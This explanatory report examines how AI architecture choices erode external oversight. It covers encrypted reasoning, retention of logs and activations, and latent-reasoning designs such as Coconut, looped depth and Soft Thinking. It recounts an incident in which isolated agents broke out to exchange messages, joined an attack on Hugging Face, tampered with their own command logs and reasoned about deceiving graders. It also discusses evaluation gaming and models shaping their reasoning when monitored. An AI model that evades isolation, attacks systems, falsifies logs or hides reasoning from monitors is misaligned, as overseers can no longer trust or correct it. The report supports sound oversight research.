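# How AI architecture choices can reduce external oversight

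## How a language model works and what records it leaves

External oversight of an AI system means monitoring, auditing and investigating it from outside the model. Overseers rely on the text a model reads and writes, the commands it issues, the logs that other software keeps, and sometimes the numbers inside the model. The amount of this evidence depends on the system's architecture, meaning the arrangement of computations inside the model and of the software around it. Developers change architectures mostly to make models faster, cheaper or more capable, but some of those changes leave overseers with less to read, record or reproduce.

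*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government research body) published in May 2026, divides oversight work by when it happens. Auditing is testing a model for concerning behavior before deployment. Monitoring is watching a system's activity while it operates. Incident investigation is working out what the system did, and why, after something has gone wrong. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal numbers to learn what it is computing, can help with any of these. Software now does much of the monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly use a second language model to read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

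A check can be external to the model, as the developer's own security team is, or external to the company, as customers, independent evaluators and public authorities are. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe that the main check on agents running inside AI companies is now other AI, which the companies often build from their own in-house models. This check is external to the model but not to the company. They propose placing independent evaluators inside the developer to test its safety claims. An internal audit team, the subject of *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), could also check a company's logging and monitoring, though it would still report to the company. The same design can affect people inside and outside the company very differently. If a developer encrypts a model's reasoning before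 sending it to customers, the developer keeps full access, but customers can no longer read most of what would otherwise have been available to them.

### One request through a transformer

Nearly all frontier systems use an architecture called the transformer, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Suppose a programmer asks such a model to add an architecture diagram to a README, the file that introduces a software project. Software first cuts the request into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each token with an integer, its position in the model's vocabulary. The model uses a table to convert each integer into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model, and every layer adjusts it. The intermediate numbers the layers produce are called activations.

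A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward network reworks each token's vector separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many of these networks and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so the layer also produces a routing decision.

Attention works by comparison. For every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a short vector. It compares the current token's query q with the key kⱼ of every token so far, itself included, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

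wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The layer then multiplies the value of each of those tokens by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the sum to update the current token's vector.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. In a model with 80 layers, eight pairs of keys and values per layer and 128 numbers in each vector, the cache holds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers for every token, or about 330 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 33 gigabytes in the cache, compared with less than one megabyte as plain English text.

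At the top of the stack the model converts the last token's vector into a score zᵢ for every entry in the vocabulary, and then into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The server draws, or samples, one token from this distribution. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and in a standard model it yields one token. The server appends that token to the text and feeds it back into the first layer. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

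A language model passes very little information from its last layer back to its first. Each token, chosen from a vocabulary of about 130,000, carries roughly 17 bits, while the activations behind the choice consist of many thousands of numbers. A later forward pass can also use the KV cache, but each layer reads only the keys and values that the same layer computed for earlier tokens. A result from the last layer can therefore return to the first only as a token, which is why models need written reasoning for hard tasks.

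A model's written reasoning is called its chain of thought (CoT). The same loop produces the CoT and the answer, but developers train reasoning models to write at length before they answer or act. Korbak and colleagues caution that the CoT is an incomplete representation of how a model reaches its output. However, it is in ordinary language, so anyone who has it can read it.

Once the answer is complete, the tokens remain. The server may keep the KV cache for a while in case the conversation continues. It overwrites the activations and routing decisions almost immediately, because nobody routinely stores data this large.

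Lost activations can be recomputed by anyone who has the same weights (the model's learned numbers) and the exact list of tokens. Running those tokens through the model again gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, and requires no random sampling because the tokens are already known. Lost reasoning text can't be reliably recovered by sampling again, because the model will usually produce different text, and nothing in the new text shows what the old text contained. An overseer who has to choose which records are kept should therefore choose the tokens and weights, and can mostly do without stored activations.

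Developers can also read activations live, before the server overwrites them. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one pattern in the activations. Taylor, summarizing *Loss of Oversight*, writes that such probes are just entering production use and that more advanced methods are too immature for broad safety-critical work.

### One agent task, step by step

A model on its own only outputs tokens. To act, it needs a harness, the ordinary software that runs its tool calls and keeps its logs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in detail, using the README request as its worked example. That harness runs on the user's machine.

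The harness first assembles the prompt. It lists the tools the model may use, adds instructions, describes the file permissions and the current folder, and puts the user's message last. OpenAI's server then adds a system message and decides the order of the first parts. At this point the customer has a record of everything except the server's system message, and OpenAI has the whole prompt.

The model then writes some reasoning, followed by a tool call. A tool call is also text, in a format that the harness can parse. This one contains the name of the tool (a command shell), the command to run ("cat README.md", which prints the file) and an identifier. The harness runs the command and labels the output with the same identifier. Then it sends the whole history back to the server and the model continues. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. Each new prompt begins with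 an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the server reuse earlier computation.

So the customer's machine and OpenAI's server both end up with the tool call and its result as text. For the reasoning, the customer's machine receives only a short readable summary and an encrypted block, which the harness sends back with the next request so that OpenAI's server can decrypt it for the model. Bolin calls these reasoning messages "proprietary". The customer stores a full copy of the agent's reasoning but can't read it, so a monitor that the customer builds can use only actions and summaries. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show users the full text, but made no recommendation either way. Users could spot and report problems, but developers would then feel pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, which could make it less informative.

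Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI keeps their decryption keys but none of their other data. Codex supports this by resending the entire conversation with each request, so the server doesn't need to store it. After an incident, the customer might hold the encrypted reasoning while OpenAI holds the key needed to read it. An investigator could read the reasoning only if the customer had saved the session and both parties cooperated.

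The loop ends with a message to the user, such as a note that the diagram is in place, but the real product is the changed file. A log of the conversation records what each command printed, which may not include everything the command did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an agent operating a web browser whose log consists of browser snapshots. These may not show that someone agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

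### Who holds which record

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defined activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, and recommended them for tracing harm to its source. Ezell and colleagues add the records an investigator would need to test an explanation of an incident. These include the inputs and outputs of every component (including the harness and any second model that checks the first), the exact model version, the temperature and random seed, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before and after use.

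The table shows the usual arrangement when a developer hosts a model and sells access to it. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, whoever runs it holds the items listed in the developer column.

| Record | What happens to it | Developer | Customer | Outside auditor or investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Stays as text | All of it | All but the server's system message | By agreement |
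| Written reasoning | Stays as text | All of it | Summary and encrypted copy | By agreement |
| Tool calls and results | Stay as text | Whatever goes back to the model | All of it | By agreement |
| Side effects of tools | Often leave no log | Little, unless it runs the tool | Whatever its own machines record | Depends on the tool's owner |
| Version, settings, times | Practice varies | Most of it | Some of it | By agreement |
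| KV cache | Lasts a short while | Brief access | None | None |
| Activations, routing decisions | Vanish after each pass | Can recompute them | None | Only with access to the weights |

Even the text is stored only for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. They suggest that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation requires.

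When records are missing, the cause of an incident can remain unknown. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let attackers extract confidential data by emailing hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories describe what happened. But Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a genuine request or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults need different fixes, and the model's reasoning text would help show which one occurred.

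Outsiders got access to much more after an incident in July 2026. During a hacking benchmark, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three researchers spend six days on its premises, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research who was working for METR. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered unreliable.

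These records had gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct them. The researchers estimated the times themselves and checked their estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. In roughly 7% of them, the agent had tampered with the record by running a different command from the one shown. All the tampering the researchers found was small in scale and easy to spot, but they could not rule out that some agent had edited its logs without being detected. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information, and it limited the published report to 30 verbatim snippets of reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version.

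About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI says it deactivated, encrypted and closed to research access after the incident. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes METR's statement that its team could not query this model and that, according to OpenAI, the company's own researchers could not either. As long as the weights are inaccessible, nobody can recompute the activations behind the transcripts. Henry also reports finding no instance of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page account, and infers that, as far as the reports show, nobody ever examined the model's internals. This inference is less certain than the lack of access to the model. The absence of those terms from METR's report is weak evidence, since its team had come to study behavior and reasoning from transcripts.

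METR has since set out what outside investigators should get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists complete transcripts or environments, staff interviews, and the ability to search the training data for similar incidents, run every model involved, and reproduce the behavior in similar situations.

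## What oversight requires and how a design can reduce it

A new design reduces oversight when overseers can read, record, attribute or reproduce less than they could with the design it replaces. A developer choosing an architecture is comparing two versions of an AI system, so the relevant baseline is the old version rather than a human employee. The new version may leave worse evidence than the old one even if both leave more than a person would. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI systems generate logs, reasoning text and activations that make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work.

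Overseers need evidence to be legible, complete, attributable, reproducible and current. A design can damage any of these properties while leaving the others intact.

Evidence is legible if people can read it. Reasoning text becomes less legible when a model drifts into its own shorthand. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that OpenAI recently printed plain-language "translations" beside some agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. They propose a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), which a language model would assign after calibration against human ratings. A high score would not show that the text is true or that a monitor can use it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a monitor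 that performed poorly on security reasoning even though the researchers had evidence that the model represented the relevant information internally and that this information had a causal influence.

Evidence is complete when no consequential step is missing. Coverage figures can be a misleading measure of completeness. According to miclchen, in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, OpenAI described a monitor in March 2026 that covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The Hugging Face attack four months later came from research evaluations, and OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on coding rather than research workloads. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current, broader monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

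Evidence is attributable when investigators can tie each act to an agent and a time. A shared password undermines this because the access log records everyone who uses it as the same user. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the internal server that supplied their software packages. It stopped issuing that credential to new workloads in early July 2026.

Evidence is reproducible when running a logged input again gives the logged output. Suppose a developer deletes an old model version and an investigator runs the logged input on its successor. If the output differs, the investigator can't tell whether the log was wrong or the new model behaves differently.

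Overseers need test results from the same system that is running. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that evaluators normally test a fixed snapshot, and that their results stay valid until the next update. A coding assistant that keeps learning from its users has no such snapshot. Even when a model's weights are fixed, the software around it can greatly change its behavior. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily its models compromised infrastructure during the same hacking benchmark, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt. A test of the finished product is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave in the laboratory.

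Some of these requirements also appear in policy documents. The companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles for managing agents, including traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment and legibility. None of the ten has reproducibility in its title.

### Records in the Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 incident tested these properties, because two companies and a team of outsiders had to work from whatever records existed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI named itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Each company held only part of the evidence, and they made the connection through ordinary security records. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved,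 and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI was investigating.

Having a record did not guarantee that staff would intervene. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, and OpenAI's staff traced the activity to an evaluation using the same benchmark. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

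The outside researchers needed to know how much of the activity their transcripts covered. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and later added 1,196 selected by a simple search for the agents' main message channel. Wijk and colleagues then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset had sent well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of the activity on the channel. They could make this check because the messages survived separately from the transcripts, which gave them a second record to compare with the first.

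The two published accounts differ on whether the agents corrupted the evidence. OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues count the swapped commands they found as tampering. Both accounts could be true if the harness received false information and the log stored it exactly, in which case protecting the log from later edits would not fix the problem.

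The volume of output made the work hard to follow. The researchers used roughly $400,000 of AI credits, and their analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The reviewing model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Checking its work was slow because short excerpts of reasoning made little sense out of context.

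OpenAI also searched the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of runs before the incident, and found that cheating had become more common during the training that led to the main model involved. In their reasoning, the agents had written very explicitly about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. Of all the records in the case, this reasoning text is the one that a change of architecture could most easily remove. If the model had done the same reasoning in internal vectors, its actions and outputs would still have been recorded, but OpenAI would have had to infer the intentions behind them.

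### Other causes of the same loss

A monitor can start to fail without any change in architecture. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three cases: the reasoning text lacks the relevant information, the text contains it in a form that readers can't follow, or the text is clear and the monitor still gets the answer wrong. Greater capability, training pressure and secrecy can all cause failures that an outside observer could mistake for effects of the architecture.

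As models improve, they can solve harder problems without writing anything down, so the text contains less of their reasoning. They may also get better at shaping that text when they know someone is monitoring them. Davies and Bearman collect the developers' own results on this ability, which a model may have without using. OpenAI reported that it was substantially higher in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1 over an earlier model with the best-performing prompt. Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for the length of the reasoning.

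Training can directly damage the reasoning text. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behavior. However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that rewarding informative reasoning improved monitorability, both in models where it had degraded and in models where it had not. It is not yet known whether the gains survive further training, but a developer can try this repair without redesigning the model.

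With secrecy, the evidence exists but someone withholds it. Davies and Bearman say a developer might withhold a model's reasoning because competitors could train their own models on it, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Access can be restored by agreement, as when developers let METR see raw chains of thought for a pilot assessment in early 2026.

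In principle, a developer could measure how much evidence a new architecture removes by restoring the old design while holding capability and training fixed. This is difficult in practice, since the main appeal of many designs is that they raise capability. Outsiders have even less information. OpenAI reported a substantial fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, and press reports said the model uses a looped design, which runs the same layers several times for each token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, so outsiders can't say how much of the fall is due to the design. Davies and Bearman therefore want qualified third parties to receive relevant architectural details as well as the raw reasoning. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share such details with evaluators when the details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it warns that the information could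 easily leak.

### What *Loss of Oversight* estimates

The UK AISI report *Loss of Oversight* is the broadest attempt to forecast these losses. Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, drawing on a literature review, their own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-governmental organizations and universities.

Each pathway has two ratings, severity and likelihood. Severity has four grades, from low to extremely high, and describes how badly the pathway would undermine the source of evidence it affects if it arose. The top grade means the pathway would substantially compromise the source and leave no clear fallback. Likelihood follows the PHIA yardstick, a scale from British intelligence analysis that ties words to ranges of probability. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the pathway reaches its listed severity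 before AI research and development is fully automated. The ratings do not cover systems far more capable than people.

These numbers are judgments that nobody can yet check against outcomes. The experts also disagreed on points that would change the conclusions, including whether latent reasoning will spread. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes another dispute, over whether developers could prevent harm by watching actions alone and blocking or reversing suspicious ones. If they could, losing the reasoning text would matter much less for monitoring, though it would still hinder investigations after an incident.

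The report concludes that oversight is likely to degrade without effective intervention, even though each pathway is uncertain. Arithmetic gives this some support. If twenty independent pathways each had a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But the real pathways share causes, so they are not independent, and a pathway that does occur might damage only one source of evidence and leave the others intact.

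The figure of more than twenty includes evaluation gaming, in which a model recognizes a test and changes its behavior. Evaluation gaming depends largely on capability, so the figure does not measure the risk from architecture either. The architectural pathways include reasoning in hidden internal states, memories stored as vectors, and weights that keep changing between sessions. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, considers rising capability the dominant problem and describes present oversight as "Not great, not terrible". Taylor also thinks many of the other risks are more preventable, which is a reason to examine design choices even if they account for a minority of the danger.

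### Whether anyone would notice

Losses of oversight from architectural changes will arguably tend to build up unnoticed, because developers measure speed and capability for every change but seldom measure oversight, and each loss looks small on its own. UK AISI makes part of this argument, warning that some loss could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the relevant properties.

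The premise about speed and capability is nearly true by definition for the designs that matter most here, because a developer that adopts a design to make its model faster will have measured the speed. The premise is weaker for changes to the surrounding software, such as a shared credential, which is adopted for convenience and which probably nobody benchmarks.

Developers have begun to measure oversight, but their reporting is incomplete. Davies and Bearman examined public disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 for five indicators: outside access to raw reasoning and architectural details, legibility, faithfulness, the share of harmful behavior that escapes the monitor, and how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning. Each indicator had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI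 has reported how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning. UK AISI published its own measurements in December 2026.

These disclosures concern chain of thought, and Taylor lists logging, reproducibility and incident response among the neglected areas. They also describe whole models, so they rarely show how much a particular design change reduced oversight. However, an audit of public documents can't detect unpublished measurements, so developers may know more than the audit suggests.

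OpenAI measured and published the fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, drew considerable scrutiny, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman infer that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability. With a loss this large and visible, better measurement alone would not have changed the decision to release.

The idea that each loss of oversight looks small rests mostly on analogy. Ezell and colleagues recount that after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI said the combination of changes that had "looked beneficial individually" might have caused the problem. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI similarly warned that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a security gap. The first case concerned a model's behavior and the second concerned network security, but logs and monitors also depend on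 many components that different teams change. The idea is clearly wrong for some designs, such as moving all of a model's reasoning out of text, which would be a large loss in one step.

Small changes can add up to a worrying loss of oversight. Suppose ten successive changes each preserve 97% of the consequential steps that the previous version recorded. If the losses are independent, the final system records 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, of the consequential steps that the original recorded. A developer that compared each version only with the previous one would see a 3% loss each time and might reasonably accept every change.

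## Reasoning in internal states instead of text

In a standard transformer, a developer can't move long reasoning out of text because of how information moves through the layers. Korbak and colleagues base much of their case for monitoring the chain of thought on this. Several newer designs remove this limit by letting the model carry intermediate results forward in a form people can't read. The model can then work through many steps without putting them into words, which researchers call latent reasoning.

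### Why a standard transformer writes long reasoning down

The argument starts from four premises:

1. Hard tasks need serial reasoning, in which each step uses the result of the step before. The model therefore needs a working memory where it can put intermediate results and read them back.
2. Within one forward pass, information only moves up through the layers, and the number of layers is fixed. One pass can therefore take only a limited number of steps in a row.
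3. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down the stack.
4. Only the sampled token travels from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

A chain of reasoning with more steps than one pass allows must therefore go through written tokens somewhere. Suppose layer 60 of an 80-layer model computes an intermediate result while processing one token. Later tokens can use that result only from layer 61 upward, so 20 layers remain to build on it, however long the text is. If the model writes the result down, the next pass can start from it with all 80 layers.

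Oversight also depends on people being able to understand the tokens, and on the harmful act being hard enough that the model must write out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues expect the tokens to be understandable by default, because models learn from human text and tend to keep using words as people do. They think written reasoning is likely to be necessary for harms that take planning and evasion, such as a model secretly copying its own weights out of the company. They leave open whether other harms require it, since a model trusted with high-stakes tasks may be able to do damage without much reasoning.

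Even if all six premises hold, they imply only that some of the information the model needs passes through the text. The text may still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what drove the model's behavior. For example, an agent moving a company's database to a new server may need to write out the steps of the move. But it might need only a few layers to decide to send a copy elsewhere, and that decision might never be written down.

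Models also write reasoning that they don't need for the task. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, and distinguish it from the necessity of doing so. This optional reasoning has helped researchers catch a good deal of misbehavior, but models can stop writing it without any change in architecture. The standard architecture therefore guarantees overseers only the reasoning that a model has to write, and latent reasoning can remove that guarantee.

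### Feeding the top layer back to the bottom

The most direct way to break the fourth premise is to send the top layer's vector back to the bottom. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, did this with a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A standard model's next input is the vector e of the sampled token. Coconut skips the sampling while the model is reasoning and feeds back the model's last vector, h:

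standard model: next input = e(sampled token)
Coconut: next input = h

Each vector fed back this way is called a continuous thought. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. After a fixed number of thoughts, a second marker switches it back to text for the answer.

An internal state can hold far more information than the token of text it replaces. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, while a token takes up about 17. The model will not use all of that capacity, but it no longer has to reduce each intermediate result to one token.

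Coconut needs multi-stage training. The model first learns from worked solutions in ordinary text. Then one or two continuous thoughts replace the first written step, further thoughts replace the second in the next stage, and so on until no written steps are left. At every stage, training scores the model only on the remaining text. Hao and colleagues point out that this objective does not train the thoughts to encode the steps they replaced, so the model may find a different way to reach the answer.

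The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The tests included grade-school math problems from GSM8k and logic puzzles from ProsQA, a dataset the researchers created. Solving a ProsQA puzzle requires finding a path through a network of relationships.

| Method | GSM8k accuracy | GSM8k tokens | ProsQA accuracy | ProsQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
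| Answer only | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Staged training, no thoughts | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |
| Staged training, filler tokens as thoughts | 24.1% | 2.2 | 96.6% | 8.2 |

On GSM8k, Coconut recovered about two thirds of the benefit of written reasoning with about a third of the tokens, counting its six continuous thoughts but not the filler tokens. On ProsQA, it beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but the same staged training without continuous thoughts came within two points of Coconut, so most of the gain came from the training schedule. A standard transformer learned to drop its written reasoning on these puzzles and did better without it. An auditor who finds a model solving such tasks without written reasoning therefore can't conclude that it has a latent channel.

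Coconut has been hard to scale. In ordinary training, the whole text is known in advance, so the hardware can process all its tokens at once. Continuous thoughts don't exist until the model computes them, so training with n thoughts takes n + 1 sequential forward passes. Large models also tend to use unrelated vectors for input and output, so a top-layer vector doesn't resemble the inputs the bottom layer normally receives. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested feeding these vectors back into QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, without retraining it. The model solved no problems and ran to its length limit every time. Researchers have since rebuilt Coconut on models larger than GPT-2, including the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

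Other designs keep the written text but also feed internal states from one token to the next. *Turbo Connection* (2026) describes a model that sends a higher layer's vector for one token into a lower layer for the next token. The longest possible chain of computation then grows with the length of the text, but training again loses much of its parallelism.

*Full-bandwidth transformer* (August 2026) offers a way to feed internal states back into the model while still training on tokens in parallel. At each step, the model combines the sampled token's vector with the top-layer vector from the previous step through a gate, a small set of learned weights that controls how much of each to use. For most of pretraining, the model learns in the ordinary way. Late in pretraining, it starts to process each text more than once. Each run after the first uses feedback vectors from the run before, so the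 model can still process the tokens in parallel. A small share of the training uses additional runs to keep the model stable.

The researchers trained models with one billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. The models matched or approached standard transformers trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens, and wrote shorter reasoning with equal or better accuracy. Generating each token added almost no overhead. The clearest saving is in training data rather than computing power, since the repeated runs use more computing power for each training token. When a reader asked how the design would compare at equal training compute, one of the researchers replied that they had too few data points for a scaling law.

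A full-bandwidth transformer could be harder for an overseer to notice than Coconut, which leaves an obvious gap in the transcript between the question and the answer. This design produces continuous, ordinary text while a second channel carries whatever the model didn't write. A monitor might see only that the reasoning had become shorter, which also happens when a developer trains a standard model to be brief. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, considers scaled-up versions especially concerning because the unreadable state can keep building on itself through an entire context window.

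### Running the same layers in a loop

Recurrent depth is the looped design that press reports attribute to GPT-6 Astra. The model runs a block of layers several times before it produces a token, which relaxes the second premise, that the number of steps in one pass is fixed. The sampled token is still the route from the top of the model back to the bottom. The best-documented public example is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) present in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*.

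Two opening layers turn the tokens into vectors, e. A block R of four layers then updates a state s, which starts from random numbers:

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

After r loops, two closing layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. The block receives e on every loop, which stabilizes the process and helps it reach the same result from any starting state. With 32 loops, each token passes through 132 layers of computation, although the model stores only eight.

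During training, the researchers picked the number of loops at random for each batch of text, averaging about 32, so that the model would work with different numbers of loops. To save memory, they computed weight updates from only the last eight loops. Their first two attempts at full scale failed. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. The successful run used about 800 billion tokens.

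Looping made a large difference on hard tasks. On GSM8k, Huginn solved no problems with one loop and 34.8% with 32 loops, or 42.1% under a more lenient way of reading its answers. A version without looping, trained on the same data, solved 1.8% of the problems after 180 billion training tokens, compared with 9.0% for the looped model at the same stage. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, Huginn's performance came close to its peak after eight loops.

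However, Huginn also wrote out its reasoning in these GSM8k tests. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that accuracy was significantly lower when researchers suppressed the written reasoning, and that more loops did not close the gap. At this scale, looping made written reasoning more effective but did not replace it.

Looping saves parameters, which reduces the memory for weights and the traffic between chips, but it does not save computation. Training Huginn took nearly as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, and running it at high loop counts can take as much as running a 50-billion-parameter one. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that every loop also delays the next token and that a standard KV cache grows in proportion to the number of loops. The added computation, delay and memory give developers a reason to keep the loop count low,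 which also limits how much the model can work out between tokens.

A log of loop counts could give overseers a little information by showing where the model did the most work, though not what the work was about. Huginn can stop looping early once its prediction settles. Geiping and colleagues found that it took 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics.

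Huginn normally starts from a new random state at every token, so very long reasoning still has to pass through text unless the loops share a cache. But Geiping and colleagues tried starting each token from the final state of the previous one. This reduced the loops needed per token by one or two, required no retraining, and gave the model the same kind of feedback channel as Coconut. To tell whether a looped model uses this option, an auditor would need to know its deployment settings as well as its architecture.

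### Replacing words with blends and invented tokens

Zhang and colleagues designed Soft Thinking to work with existing models and no training at all. The model computes its usual probabilities for the next token, but the server doesn't pick one. It feeds back a weighted average of the token vectors:

next input = Σₖ pₖ e(k)

If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "add" plus 0.4 times the vector for "multiply". The method blends only the 10 or 15 most likely tokens, and it returns to ordinary tokens for the answer. Models are not trained on such blends and can start repeating themselves, so a rule called Cold Stop ends the reasoning once the model has been very confident for a set number of steps.

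On four math and science tests, Soft Thinking raised QwQ-32B's average accuracy from 83.8% to 86.3% and shortened its correct solutions by 11.6%. Another 32-billion-parameter model had the largest reduction in length, 22.4%, and its accuracy rose by 1.7 points. A 70-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 points, and its correct solutions were 17.9% shorter. These are the largest models on which anyone has tested the designs in this group, and the method adds little computation to each step. But the researchers tried many combinations of settings and reported the best ones, so the results probably overstate the method's benefits.

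Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) got worse results from Soft Thinking in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. They tested three 32-billion-parameter models, including the two that Zhang and colleagues had used, on eight benchmarks. Plain Soft Thinking averaged 2.3 to 6.4 points below ordinary sampled reasoning. Cold Stop may explain part of the disagreement, since QwQ-32B scored 76.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition in their test, while Zhang and colleagues reported 83.3% with Cold Stop and 73.3% without it.

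Wu and colleagues then examined nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B. At each step they compared the model's prediction after the blend with its prediction after the most likely token alone, and the two were almost the same. When they blended two different words with a 60–40 split, the model seemed to process both in the first two or three layers, and then the influence of the lower-weighted word faded. The model was following the most likely token rather than exploring many paths at once. Adding random noise to the blends eliminated the loss in accuracy and put the method up to about a point ahead of ordinary reasoning.

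This is fairly reassuring for oversight. A monitor could read the most likely token in each blend and get nearly the same reasoning the model was acting on. Zhang and colleagues printed a solution to 43 × 34 this way, and it reads like normal working. A full record would also take little storage, since the server would only need to save about 15 tokens and their weights at each step.

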